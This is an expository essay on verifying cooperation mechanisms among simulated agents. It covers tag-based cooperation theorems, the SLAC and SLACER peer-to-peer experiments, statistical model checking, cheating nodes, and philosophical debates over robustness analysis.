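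These figures are already lower because the agents are interchangeable. Tracking each agent separately would give 20¹⁰⁰ states with ten tags, or about 10¹³⁰. If the tags are interchangeable too, so that only the sizes of the groups matter, the number of compositions falls by a factor of at most 3.6 million. That leaves at least 1.3 × 10¹⁵, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 11 petabytes.

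Another approach is to look for one proof that covers populations of every size. *Checking Qualitative Liveness Properties of Replicated Systems with Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) presents a method that does this for systems of interchangeable agents, including protocols in which agents work out which of two opinions has a majority. But the method checks only whether something happens with probability 1, and some of the majority protocols give the right answer only with high probability. For these, the method verified that the agents always reach a stable consensus, but it did not establish how likely that consensus is to be correct. The designer of a fallible cooperation mechanism usually needs to know that probability.

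Ben-Or's protocol raises similar difficulties, because the numbers of computers and rounds can both grow without limit. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) describes how to model it for machine checking with any number of computers. Work on probabilities is less advanced. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) notes that existing tools can efficiently check whether a finite model reaches a goal with probability 1. Getting a finite model of such a protocol is still hard, even when the number of computers is fixed.

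People who study evolving populations often assume instead that mutations are extremely rare, which is how Traulsen and Nowak reduced their model to 20 states. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), this assumption also tends to make simulations many orders of magnitude faster. But as that paper's title indicates, the amount of mutation can affect how much players cooperate when they meet repeatedly. A result for extremely rare mutation may therefore not apply to a population that mutates often.

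### Strategies that must survive wrong probabilities

Designers usually estimate transition probabilities from data, so a proof that depends on exact values may not apply to the real system. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Berthon, Katoen and colleagues ask whether a group of agents has a strategy that works for every set of probabilities within a given range.

Their running example has two companies that share a river. At each step, each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If only one company treats its water, river quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5 + x, and high quality lasts another step with probability 0.75 − x. The unknown x lies between 0 and 0.25. Starting from normal quality, a company that always treats its water can therefore expect high quality after two steps with probability at least

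(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x) = 0.375 + 0.25x − x².

This is never below 0.375 anywhere in the range, because the gain in the first factor makes up for the loss in the second.

Berthon and colleagues also consider errors that can affect each probability separately. If x is zero and every probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, one company can guarantee only a 0.45 chance of high quality at the next step, instead of 0.5. Two companies that both treat their water can still guarantee a 0.95 chance.

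The difficulty of answering such questions depends on the type of uncertainty. If every probability may vary by a fixed margin, a program can check in polynomial time whether the agents will reach a goal with the required probability whatever they do. Finding out whether a group has a strategy that works is probably harder. Berthon and colleagues place that problem in Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could guess a solution and consult a perfect solver for NP problems, such as large logic puzzles. The same bound holds if a fixed number of unknowns, like x, affect several probabilities together. If the number of unknowns is not fixed, the bound rises to a class of problems about real numbers that is probably much harder.

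These results apply to agents with a fixed amount of memory. If agents have unlimited memory but only partial information about the system, no program can answer the question in every case. The results are also upper bounds on difficulty, so the problems may be easier than these bounds.

For large populations, the more serious limitation is that Berthon and colleagues measure difficulty against the size of the system's full description, including the list of its states. A polynomial-time method is little help if that list has 4.9 × 10²¹ entries. Their work shows that questions about robustness can have exact answers for small models, but it does not remove state explosion.

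### Must tags change faster than strategies?

Tag mechanisms allow a direct comparison between simulation and proof. Hales's simulations in *Change Your Tags Fast!* suggest that tags must mutate faster than strategies for cooperation to reach high levels. He attributes this to tag mutation spreading groups of helpers, while strategy mutation produces the free riders who ruin them. When Hales and Arteconi applied the idea to networks, where an agent's links serve as its tag, they set the mutation rate at 0.01 for links and 0.001 for strategies.

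Traulsen and Nowak later proved a similar-sounding condition, b/c > 1 + 2u/v, where, as before, u refers to mutations of the strategy alone and v to mutations of strategy and tag together.

A uniform population switches between cooperation and defection only when a suitable mutant appears and takes over. In a large population with weak selection, the four kinds of switch have the following relative rates, where k is a small positive number that measures the effect of payoffs.

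| Switch | Relative rate |
|---|---|
| Defectors to cooperators with the same tag | u(1 − 3ck) |
| Defectors to cooperators with a different tag | v(1 + (b − c)k) |
| Cooperators to defectors with the same tag | u(1 + 3ck) |
| Cooperators to defectors with a different tag | v(1 − 2(b − c)k) |

Cooperators are ahead if the first two rates add up to more than the last two. This simplifies to the published condition, v(b − c) > 2uc.

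Suppose there are ten tags and an agent is equally likely to mutate into any other combination of tag and strategy. Then v is nine times u, and the threshold is 1 + 2/9, or about 1.22. A benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5 give a ratio of 2, which is well above the threshold. With only two tags, v equals u and the threshold is 3, so the same ratio is too low.

This does not prove Hales's claim. The formula leaves out mutations that change only the tag, because a switch from all-red cooperators to all-blue cooperators leaves the amount of cooperation unchanged. With two tags and equal mutation rates, agents change their tags exactly as often as their strategies, yet cooperators are still favored if b/c exceeds 3. In the earlier example of a tag made of ten binary digits, tags change about ten times as often as strategies, but the threshold is about 21. The two results differ mainly because Hales's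 explanation depends on many groups existing at the same time, while Traulsen and Nowak's formula applies when there is nearly always only one group.

The proof also applies only to a large, well-mixed population with weak selection, rare mutation, and strategy mutations that are equally likely in both directions. Traulsen and Nowak's illustrative run, with 50 agents, falls outside this range. Weak selection would require β to be far below 1/50, but they used 1. Mutation wasn't rare either. At their rate of 0.01, a new mutant appears about every 100 learning events, while a mutant with no advantage that succeeds in taking over all 50 agents needs about 2,450. The run therefore illustrates the general process but doesn't test the formula. In separate simulations with 100 agents, they found that the threshold rises with the mutation rate, because a more mixed population favours defectors.

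A later theorem comes much closer to Hales's finding. Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution of Cooperation by Phenotypic Similarity*, allow many tags to exist at once. Each tag is a whole number that mutation moves up or down by one, and cooperators help only agents with exactly the same tag. Cooperation does best when tag mutations are common and strategy mutations are rare, relative to one mutation per generation in the whole population.

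In that case, the derivation needs only three probabilities for randomly chosen agents. Let z be the probability that two agents share a tag, and let x be the average number of strategy mutations per generation in the whole population. The probability that two agents share both tag and strategy is g = z(1 − 0.5x). For three agents, the probability that the first two share a strategy and the last two share a tag is h = z(1 − 0.933x). Cooperators do better if bg − cz > (b − c)h, or equivalently b(g − h) > c(z − h). Substituting the three values gives 0.433b > 0.933c, so b/c must exceed 1 + 2/√3, which is about 2.15.

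Antal and colleagues found that their calculations closely matched their simulations, including at a higher strategy mutation rate where the threshold for large populations is about 2.57. They conclude that faster tag mutation and slower strategy mutation both favour cooperators. This supports the direction of Hales's claim and gives a reason for it, which is that frequent tag changes reduce contact between cooperators and defectors.

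But the result depends on having an unlimited supply of tags. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (Kroumi, 2026) keeps that assumption but lets cooperators sometimes help agents with slightly different tags, and fast tag mutation still brings the threshold close to its minimum. *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (Kroumi, 2026) instead uses a finite set of tags arranged in a loop, or in a higher-dimensional version of one. There the threshold grows without limit when tag mutation is either very rare or very fast, so the best rate is in between. If tags change too quickly in a finite set, unrelated agents often end up with the same tag by chance, and sharing a tag is no longer evidence that two agents inherited the same strategy.

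Someone who simulated a few moderate mutation rates could easily miss that reversal. The proofs are therefore a more reliable guide than Hales's simulations to which way to change the mutation rates, at least in the models the proofs cover.

These theorems are much less informative about how much cooperation to expect. They all assume weak selection, under which cooperators and defectors are almost equally common, and "favoured" means only that cooperators' share exceeds half. With ten tags, b = 2, c = 1 and k = 0.01, the rates in the table give cooperators a long-run share of 50.5%. Hales was looking for high levels of cooperation. A designer who needs 70% could satisfy every condition in these theorems and still fall well short.

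## The case for experiment: intended behaviour as a hypothesis

A designer who needs 70% cooperation can run the mechanism and measure how much it produces. The runs can use the payoffs, mutation rates and population size the designer has in mind, without assuming weak selection or rare mutation. Edmonds and Bryson want designers to rely mainly on this kind of testing. They regard the intended behaviour of a complex system as the first hypothesis to test, and one likely to be wrong.

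Debugging already works like this on a small scale, since a programmer guesses what the code will do, runs it and revises the guess. Edmonds and Bryson cite an adage that programming is 10% design and implementation and 90% debugging, and complain that research on multi-agent systems concentrates on the 10%.

### Publishing claims with the code

Edmonds and Bryson want reusable code to be published with hypotheses that anyone can check by rerunning the code. The predicted results should be unlikely to come about by chance. Testers then add the parameter ranges they covered, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. An engineer who needs the code to work outside those ranges can run more tests or look for other code. Edmonds and Bryson compare this to the way many people test and maintain Linux, except that engineers could base their trust on explicit records.

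Their example is a genetic algorithm, which searches for a solution by copying and mutating candidates. A record might state that, on random problems with a single solution of size n, an algorithm with m candidates and 10% mutation finds the solution within t generations with probability D(n, m, t). The record has to name a class of problems because the "No Free Lunch" theorems show that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Likewise, a record for a cooperation mechanism has to state the payoffs and the kinds of agents that may take part.

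### How SLAC and SLACER work

SLAC and its successor SLACER are good test cases because the rules, the settings and some of the failures are published. Both algorithms run on every computer, or node, in a peer-to-peer network. A node's links are a list of other nodes' addresses, so it can easily change neighbours. Each node also has a strategy, either to cooperate or to defect.

Hales and Arteconi describe SLACER as a loop:

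1. The node plays one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with randomly chosen neighbours and works out its average payoff.
2. It compares this payoff with that of a node chosen at random from the whole network. If the other node did at least as well, the first node copies its strategy, drops each of its own old links with probability W, and links to the other node and all of that node's neighbours.
3. After copying, it changes its strategy with probability 0.001. With probability 0.01 it mutates its links, which means dropping each one with probability W and adding a link to a random node.
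4. It resets its payoff to zero and starts again.

A node can have at most 20 links, and drops old ones at random to make room for new ones. SLAC is the special case in which W = 1, so a node that copies another drops all its old links.

The payoffs in the SLACER experiments were T = 1.9, R = 1, P = 0.0002 and S = 0.0001. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 1.9 per game, while cooperators in an undisturbed cluster earn 1. But nodes that copy the defector also link to it, so it gradually acquires defecting neighbours. Once fewer than about 53% (1/1.9) of its partners cooperate, it earns less than 1 per game, and its cluster shrinks, as a tag group does after free riders ruin it.

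### What the runs showed

Hales started SLAC with every node defecting and measured how long it took for 99% of nodes to cooperate. He did 10 runs for each network size. Larger networks took no longer than smaller ones, and further runs with more than 100,000 nodes gave the same result.

Hales and Arteconi repeated this test for SLACER with 2,000 to 64,000 nodes, again with 10 runs per size, and measured the time to reach 98% cooperation. Individual runs finished within about 10 cycles of the average for their size. With W = 0.9, the network needed at most about 40 more cycles than with W = 1. Cooperation then fluctuated around a steady average.

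Escaping universal defection depends on ties. When every node defects, they all earn the same, so every comparison leads to copying and the nodes form tight clusters. Meanwhile, in a network of 2,000 nodes, mutation turns about two nodes per cycle into cooperators. Eventually two cooperators are neighbours and earn much more than anyone else. In the 2,000-node run that Hales and Arteconi describe, this happened just before cycle 20, and cooperation then spread quickly across the whole network.

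Hales also tried SLAC on a simulated file-sharing network. Each node could handle 100 queries per cycle and divided this capacity between sending its own queries and processing other nodes' queries. A node found a match, or "hit", for 40% of the queries it processed. In networks without SLAC, where nodes divided their capacity at random, the average node sent 49.45 queries and got 20.13 hits. This is about what one would expect, since nodes reserved half their capacity on average for other nodes' queries, and 40% of 50 is 20.

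With SLAC, nodes copied the nodes that got the most hits. A node could get more hits by sending more queries, but for hits to rise across the network, nodes had to process more queries. Selfish behaviour increased for the first few cycles, then queries fell and hits rose. Hales measured how long networks took to exceed 30 hits per node, again with 10 runs per size. To reach that level, nodes had to reserve an average of more than 75 units of capacity for other nodes. Results varied less between runs in larger networks.

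Hales and Arteconi also tested SLACER by resetting randomly chosen nodes to defection, which simulated newcomers replacing nodes that had left. Even after they reset half the network in one cycle, high cooperation returned within a few cycles.

Hales and Arteconi also tried two update schemes. In one, the nodes played a batch of games before any of them compared payoffs. In the other, each node had a 10% chance of comparing payoffs after every game. All their conclusions about SLACER held in both of their independent implementations.

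### When the network splits or cooperation falls

With W = 1, nodes cooperated with their neighbours, but the network broke into separate pieces. The largest piece had about 150 nodes regardless of the size of the network. In a network of 64,000 nodes, a node could reach at most about 0.2% of the others through chains of links. Such a network meets the target of 98% cooperation but would be useless for passing messages between distant nodes, a failure of validation that counting cooperators would not reveal.

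Hales and Arteconi developed SLACER to fix this. With W = 0.9, nodes keep a few old links when they move, and almost all of them end up in one connected network, where chains of cooperators connect most pairs. Keeping more old links reduced cooperation. With W = 0.7, the share of cooperators averaged about 80% and never exceeded 90%. With W = 0.5, it swung widely around 60% and never exceeded 70%. The old links probably weaken the clusters that punish defectors, because a node that moves away brings some of its former neighbours with it.

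A record of the kind that Edmonds and Bryson propose could look like this for SLACER.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Starting from universal defection, at least 98% of nodes will cooperate |
| Network | 2,000 to 64,000 nodes, with at most 20 links each |
| Payoffs | T = 1.9, R = 1, P = 0.0002, S = 0.0001 |
| Link-dropping probability W | 0.9 |
| Mutation rates | 0.001 for strategies, 0.01 for links |
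| Runs | 10 for each network size tested |
| Failures | None |
| Statistical strength | For each size, 95% confidence that fewer than about 26% of runs would fail |
| Known failures outside this range | About 80% cooperation at W = 0.7 and 60% at W = 0.5; a fragmented network at W = 1 |
| Assumption | Every node follows the algorithm and reports its payoff, links and strategy honestly |

The next tester would have to add a time limit, because no finite test could refute the claim without one. The claim also covers only reaching 98%, so an operator would want a separate claim about how long cooperation lasts.

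### What ten clean runs establish

If a mechanism fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.26 and n = 10, this is about 5%. Ten runs without a failure are therefore good evidence against a failure rate above 26%, but they are compatible with much lower rates that would still matter. For example, a mechanism that fails one time in ten would succeed in all ten runs 35% of the time.

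Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives the number of clean runs needed for a stricter bound.

| Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. If one run fails, establishing a bound of 0.1% takes about 4,740 runs in total. Testers should decide the number of runs in advance, because someone who stops as soon as the results look good tends to underestimate the failure rate.

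The length of each run matters too. Suppose a cooperative network collapses with probability 0.001 per cycle. Ten runs of 100 cycles each have a 37% chance of all avoiding collapse, yet a network that stays in use for 10,000 cycles is almost certain to collapse at least once.

Each of these bounds applies to a single parameter setting. Combining 60 clean runs across six network sizes would give a bound of 4.9%, but only on the average failure rate across those sizes. Small networks could plausibly fail more often than large ones, since Hales found more variation between runs in small file-sharing networks.

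Testing every combination of parameter values quickly requires too many runs. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 settings, and 2,995 runs for each setting would come to about 300 million runs. Choosing a new setting at random for every run requires far fewer. With this method, 2,995 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the average failure rate over the whole range is below 0.1%. The mechanism could still fail every time in some small part of the range, so the low average doesn't help an engineer whose system operates there.

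In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm supports making testable hypotheses but argues that experiment alone is not enough, because there are too many possible systems and configurations to try. He wants a formal element to keep the search focused on what the system is for. Theorems about simplified models can help. Those on tags, for example, indicate which way to change the mutation rates, and simulation can then measure how much cooperation results.

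### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking makes this kind of testing systematic. The user chooses error bounds and states a precise property, such as "At least 98% of nodes will be cooperating at cycle 200." A program then simulates the system repeatedly, checks each run for the property, and stops when it has enough runs to give an answer within those bounds.

If the user wants to estimate the probability that a run has the property, a standard formula gives a sufficient number of runs:

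n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the permitted chance of missing the true value by more than that margin. With δ = 0.05, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 runs, and a margin of 1 point takes 18,445.

For the two-state population, the exact probability of cooperating for 100 generations without a collapse was about 0.37. A statistical checker with 18,445 runs would estimate this to within 0.01 at least 95% of the time. The exact calculation is better for a system this small, but the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states, so 18,445 are also enough for the population with 4.9 × 10²¹ possible compositions. Each run takes longer in a larger system, but the program never has to list the states.

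Often the user only wants to know whether the probability is high enough. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, can answer this with fewer runs by updating a score after each one. Suppose the user wants to distinguish a success rate of at least 95% from one of at most 90%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. Each success adds ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054, to the score, and each failure subtracts ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693, so one failure cancels about 13 successes. The program accepts the higher rate if the score reaches 2.94 and the lower rate if it falls to −2.94. It can accept the mechanism after 55 successes in a row or reject it after five failures in a row. If the true rate is between 90% and 95%, the program may give either answer.

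This method would improve on the SLACER experiments by making the testers choose a time limit and an acceptable error before they start. It still has trouble with very rare failures, which take many runs to observe.

Open networks pose a more serious difficulty, because the simulation needs a probability for every choice, including those made by the people who control the nodes. Someone who wants to exploit the network will not pick a behaviour at random from a known distribution. A tester can simulate one type of cheater at a time, but the error bounds then apply only to that type.

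### Nodes that cheat

Hales and Arteconi assumed that nodes would send correct payoffs, links and strategies to one another. They acknowledge the objection that this takes for granted the trust SLACER is supposed to create. A node could claim an enormous payoff to attract links, or pretend to cooperate while defecting.

Nodes can also cheat without lying, by always defecting. Hales had not tested such nodes. The selfish nodes in his experiments copy others, so they start cooperating when cooperators do better. He expected SLAC to tolerate some permanent defectors but thought a large number might do serious damage. He suspected the worst case would be defectors that keep looking for cooperative neighbourhoods, exploit one and then move on.

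In *Tags and Image Scoring for Robust Cooperation*, Griffiths (2008) tested permanent cheaters in a related mechanism, the tag-donation model of Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod. Each agent has a tag between 0 and 1 and helps neighbours whose tags are close enough to its own. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Cheaters accept help but never give any. Griffiths used 100 agents with 49 neighbours each and averaged the results over 10 runs.

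He also tested a repair in which agents accept larger differences in tags if they see a lot of helping among their neighbours.

| Share of cheaters | Donation rate without the repair | Donation rate with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 95% |
| 5% | 18% | 69% |
| 10% | 16% | 61% |
| 20% | 17% | 41% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |

If 5% of agents stopped giving and nobody else changed, the donation rate would fall from 62% to about 59%. It actually fell to 18%, so the cheaters must have caused most of the other agents to stop helping. The repair made a large difference, but it also raised donations when there were no cheaters, so part of its benefit comes from making agents more generous in general. Even with the repair, making 5% of agents cheaters lowered the donation rate by 26 percentage points.

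Griffiths and Luck, in *Norm Emergence in Tag-Based Cooperation*, later tested the donation model with 30% cheaters, 10 neighbours per agent and lower mutation rates. Without any repair, the donation rate was 20.4%. It rose to 47.5% when agents took account of how much helping they observed, and to 57% when they could instead replace half of their links, dropping the neighbours that had helped least and asking the best ones to recommend replacements. Using both methods gave 68.6%, close to the maximum of 70% possible when 30% of potential donors never give.

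When tags mutated ten times as often, the donation rate was 3.2% without any repair but still 63.1% with both repairs. The repairs therefore helped at more than one mutation rate.

These results are weaker evidence about SLAC than they may seem. Griffiths and Luck write that the peer-to-peer results of Hales and Edmonds, which came from SLAC, do not hold up when there are cheaters. But the agents in Griffiths's 2008 experiments had fixed neighbours, whereas SLAC works by letting nodes abandon neighbourhoods that defectors have ruined. Replacing links helped in the later experiments, which suggests that this freedom could help a lot. But those agents chose whom to drop by watching how their neighbours behaved. SLAC nodes instead rely on payoff reports, which a cheater could falsify.

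Hales and Arteconi had already suggested defences against false reports. A node could check another node's report with that node's neighbours. Alternatively, nodes could stop comparing payoffs and move or change strategy whenever they are dissatisfied, so liars would gain nothing by inflating their payoffs. Hales and Arteconi also point out that SLAC already lets selfish nodes search the whole network for the behaviour with the highest payoff and copy it. Cooperation therefore survives at least the kind of collusion in which nodes share information about which behaviour does best.

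The developers of SLAC and SLACER also tested cheaters directly, before Griffiths published his results. *Greedy Cheating Liars and the Fools who Believe Them* (Babaoglu, Arteconi and Hales, 2007) studied nodes that lie to increase their own payoff and "nihilist" nodes that try to destroy cooperation. It found that the network could maintain reasonable levels of cooperation with a limited number of nihilists, and that a certain percentage of greedy liars improved some measures of performance. *Evolutionary methods for self-organizing cooperation in peer-to-peer networks* (Arteconi, 2008) also reports that selfish cheaters sometimes helped cooperation to form under SLAC.

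A defector does best when its neighbours cooperate, so it has an incentive to pose as a successful cooperator so that other nodes copy it and cooperate. A nihilist has no such incentive. A record for SLACER should therefore treat the type and number of cheaters as parameters, with separate runs for each type, instead of listing honesty as an assumption.

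## The case for robustness as evidence, and its critics

Even if a program produces cooperation in a thousand runs, the mechanism being tested may not be the cause. Every run could depend on the same incidental feature, such as the order in which the program updates its agents, and the cooperation would then be an artefact of that feature. More runs of the same program will not expose this, but changing the feature might.

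Philosophers of science disagree about how much to trust a result because it holds under such changes. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) write in *Robustness analysis* that the practice is common among modellers but that its value as evidence is contested. Most of the debate concerns models in biology and economics, but the arguments apply fairly directly to cooperation mechanisms.

### Different simplifications, same core

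Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, started from the problem that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured parameters. Nobody could solve these equations, or understand the solution if a computer did. So biologists simplify, and then cannot easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or the simplifications.

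Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, he calls what they agree on a robust theorem. He describes truth as "the intersection of independent lies".

One of his robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a broad range of conditions. His first model has two habitats and gives every type of organism the same shape of tolerance curve. The second has a continuous range of conditions and lets the curve take any shape, as long as its total area stays fixed. Both ignore genetics, so he added a third model with a single gene that comes in two versions. All three support the theorem.

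His example of a fragile result is that populations with a higher growth rate are smaller on average. It can be derived from a standard equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r its growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. But in this equation a high r also makes the population crash faster whenever it exceeds K, which nobody intended r to represent. Levins notes that an extra term for predation, −px, can reverse the result. In a constant environment the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, doubling r from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the population from 500 to 750.

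### Finding what produces the result

Agreement among models is only the first step for Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*. The researcher should then find the structure that the models have in common and that produces the result. His main example is a model of V prey and P predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. The populations cycle endlessly, averaging m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators on average. For example, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, changing r from 1 to 0.8 and m from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the average number of prey from 500 to 700 and lowers the average number of predators from 100 to 80. This effect is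 called the Volterra principle.

If the environment can support only 2,000 prey, the endless cycles disappear, but the principle still holds. The same pesticide still raises the prey from 500 to 700, and now lowers the predators from 75 to 52. Weisberg reports that the principle also holds when there is a limit to how much each predator can eat. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, add that it has been reproduced in simulations of individual animals, which use no population equations.

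In all these models, prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Weisberg therefore states the robust theorem this way: other things being equal, if a system has this structure, a general pesticide will help the prey and hurt the predators. The researcher then looks for conditions under which a system has the structure but does not respond this way.

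A claim about tags could have the same form: "Other things being equal, if helpers mostly meet agents with their own tag, and new groups form faster than free riders ruin old ones, the population will keep cooperating." An engineer using this claim would still have to show that a particular network meets both conditions and that nothing else interferes.

### Independent routes, and twelve models that were not independent

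*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) extends the idea to instruments, experiments and derivations. If m independent methods each go wrong with probability p, they all go wrong with probability pᵐ. For three methods that each go wrong 20% of the time, that is 0.8%. In a single long argument, by contrast, every step has to be right. With 20 steps and a 1% chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error is 18%. Checking a proof by computer removes much of this risk, but most arguments about cooperation are not in a form that a computer can check.

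The multiplication works only if the errors are independent. Wimsatt's cautionary example comes from research on group selection, the process in which some groups outlast or outreproduce others. Group selection could in principle favour traits that harm the individual. In 1978 Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of it, and nearly all of them implied that it rarely matters. Yet in his own experiments with flour beetles, group selection was often strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction.

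Wade found five unrealistic assumptions that were common in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups. This would be especially damaging in a model of tags, where cooperation depends on new groups. Wimsatt calls agreement that comes from shared assumptions like these pseudorobustness.

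### Changing parameters, structure or program

Researchers can vary a cooperation model in three main ways, which expose different errors.

| What changes | Example | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Raising the tag mutation rate from 0.001 to 0.01 | A result that needs particular numbers | Any rule that creates the result by itself |
| Structure | Replacing an unlimited supply of tags with a finite one | A simplification that creates the result | Assumptions that both versions make |
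| Program | Having another team write the code from the description | Coding errors and unstated choices | Mistakes in the description |

Biologists sometimes argue that one explanatory model is more plausible than its competitors because its result holds more robustly as the parameters vary. *Inference to the More Robust Explanation* (2018) analyses this kind of argument.

Success under one kind of change is weak evidence of success under the others. For example, the agreement between SLACER's two implementations is good evidence against a coding error, but it is no evidence about lying nodes, because both implementations assumed honest ones. Runs of a random mechanism differ even when the program is the same, so researchers comparing two programs have to use averages and spreads over many runs and decide beforehand how large a difference would count as disagreement.

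### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argue that agreement among models is not evidence that a result is true, except in unusual circumstances. Weisberg sets out their argument as three cases. If researchers know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever all the models imply must be true. If they know that every model is false, or if they do not know whether any is true, the agreement establishes nothing about the world. Researchers usually turn to robustness because all their models are idealised, and therefore false.

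Orzack and Sober also point out that Levins's models cannot be independent, because he requires them to share an assumption. They object that he is offering confirmation without data, since comparing models produces no new observations.

The critics are right that agreement among false models does not guarantee that their shared result is true. Levins replied in 1993 that he had not meant robustness to replace observation, which researchers need both to choose the core of a model and to test its predictions. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, he always regarded truth as provisional. Weisberg answers that a robust theorem is only the claim that a certain structure leads to a certain result. Its support comes from earlier successes in using the same kind of mathematics to represent similar systems. That support seems adequate for the conditional claim, but researchers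 still have to find out whether a real system has the structure.

How much the objection matters for cooperation mechanisms depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a set of published rules keeps simulated agents cooperating, the simulation does not need to resemble anything, because each program that follows the rules is itself an example of what the claim describes. The objection applies in full to the claim that real users of a file-sharing network will cooperate.

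### Untested assumptions that models share

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) write in *Buyer beware* that the power of robustness analysis "has been greatly exaggerated". They regard it as a way to discover hypotheses but not to confirm them, for two reasons.

The first objection is that modellers replace some of their false assumptions but never all of them, so the result may depend on one that remains. The second is that models are rarely independent of one another. Modellers take their alternatives from a standard toolbox, often work within a single mathematical framework, and may choose assumptions because they preserve the result. One of the critics' examples is a theorem that different types of auction earn the seller the same amount on average. The theorem holds under many changes to its assumptions, but fails if the bidders' valuations are not independent.

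In reply to the first point, Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that every model contains idealisations, so a demand to remove them all would disqualify every model. They separate substantial assumptions, which describe the causes at work, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. Robustness analysis can show that a result does not need a particular tractability assumption, but it cannot justify a result that depends on a false substantial assumption. They count the auction example as a success for the method, because varying the assumptions revealed which one the theorem needs.

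To illustrate independence, they use a model in which businesses cluster together when transport is cheap. The modeller can assume that transport costs rise in proportion to distance, or that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to distort the result in the same way, and the clustering appears with either.

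They concede that a couple of alternatives from a modeller's usual toolbox do not provide independent evidence. They rely instead on the wider community, where people have different skills and an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile. This is the weakest part of the reply. The twelve models of group selection came from both sympathisers and sceptics but still shared the same false assumptions, and it took an experiment to prompt a closer look.

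### How much three successes are worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that a researcher gives equal probability to two explanations of some cooperative runs. Either the mechanism really produces cooperation, in which case every variant will cooperate, or the result is an artefact, in which case each variant will cooperate with probability 0.3. Bayes' theorem gives the updated belief that the effect is real after three variants have passed:

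0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 1/1.027, or about 0.97.

This assumes that an artefact would pass or fail each test independently. If all three variants share the feature that creates the artefact, they pass or fail together, so an artefact passes all three tests with probability 0.3 rather than 0.027. The updated belief is then 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

| Variants that have passed | Belief if they are independent | Belief if they share the feature |
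|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

A researcher usually does not know which column applies. Suppose that, if the result is an artefact, there is a 20% chance that all the variants share its cause. An artefact then passes three tests with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 0.082, and belief rises to 0.92. Even an unlimited number of successes with further variants of the same sort could not raise belief above 1/1.06, or about 0.94, because all the variants might still share a cause.

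The example also assumes that a real effect passes every test, so a single failure would refute it. This assumption is too strict for a fallible mechanism. If a real effect passes each independent test with probability 0.9, three passes still raise belief to 0.96, while two passes and one failure leave it at 0.56. The failure cancels most of the gain from the two passes but does not refute the effect.

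### Variants that rule out a rival explanation

Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that good robustness arguments often use tests that are far from independent, and that making variants as different as possible is the wrong goal, although the calculation might suggest it.

His main example begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water. Brown suspected that the movement was peculiar to that species, but other pollen moved in the same way. Powdered minerals moved too, including a fragment of the Sphinx, so the movement did not depend on living matter. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Einstein explained the movement in 1905 as the effect of molecules in the liquid, and the physicist Jean Perrin cited these experiments in support of that explanation.

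Most of the experiments were nearly identical. Pollen in water and mineral dust in water share almost every possible source of error, so if one experiment is misleading, we should doubt the other too. The mineral dust was still a valuable test, because the dust should not have moved if living matter caused the movement.

On Schupbach's account, a new variant counts as evidence if we would strongly expect the result again under the favoured explanation, but would expect it to disappear under a rival explanation of the earlier successes. If the result appears again, it effectively eliminates the rival and strengthens the case for the favoured explanation.

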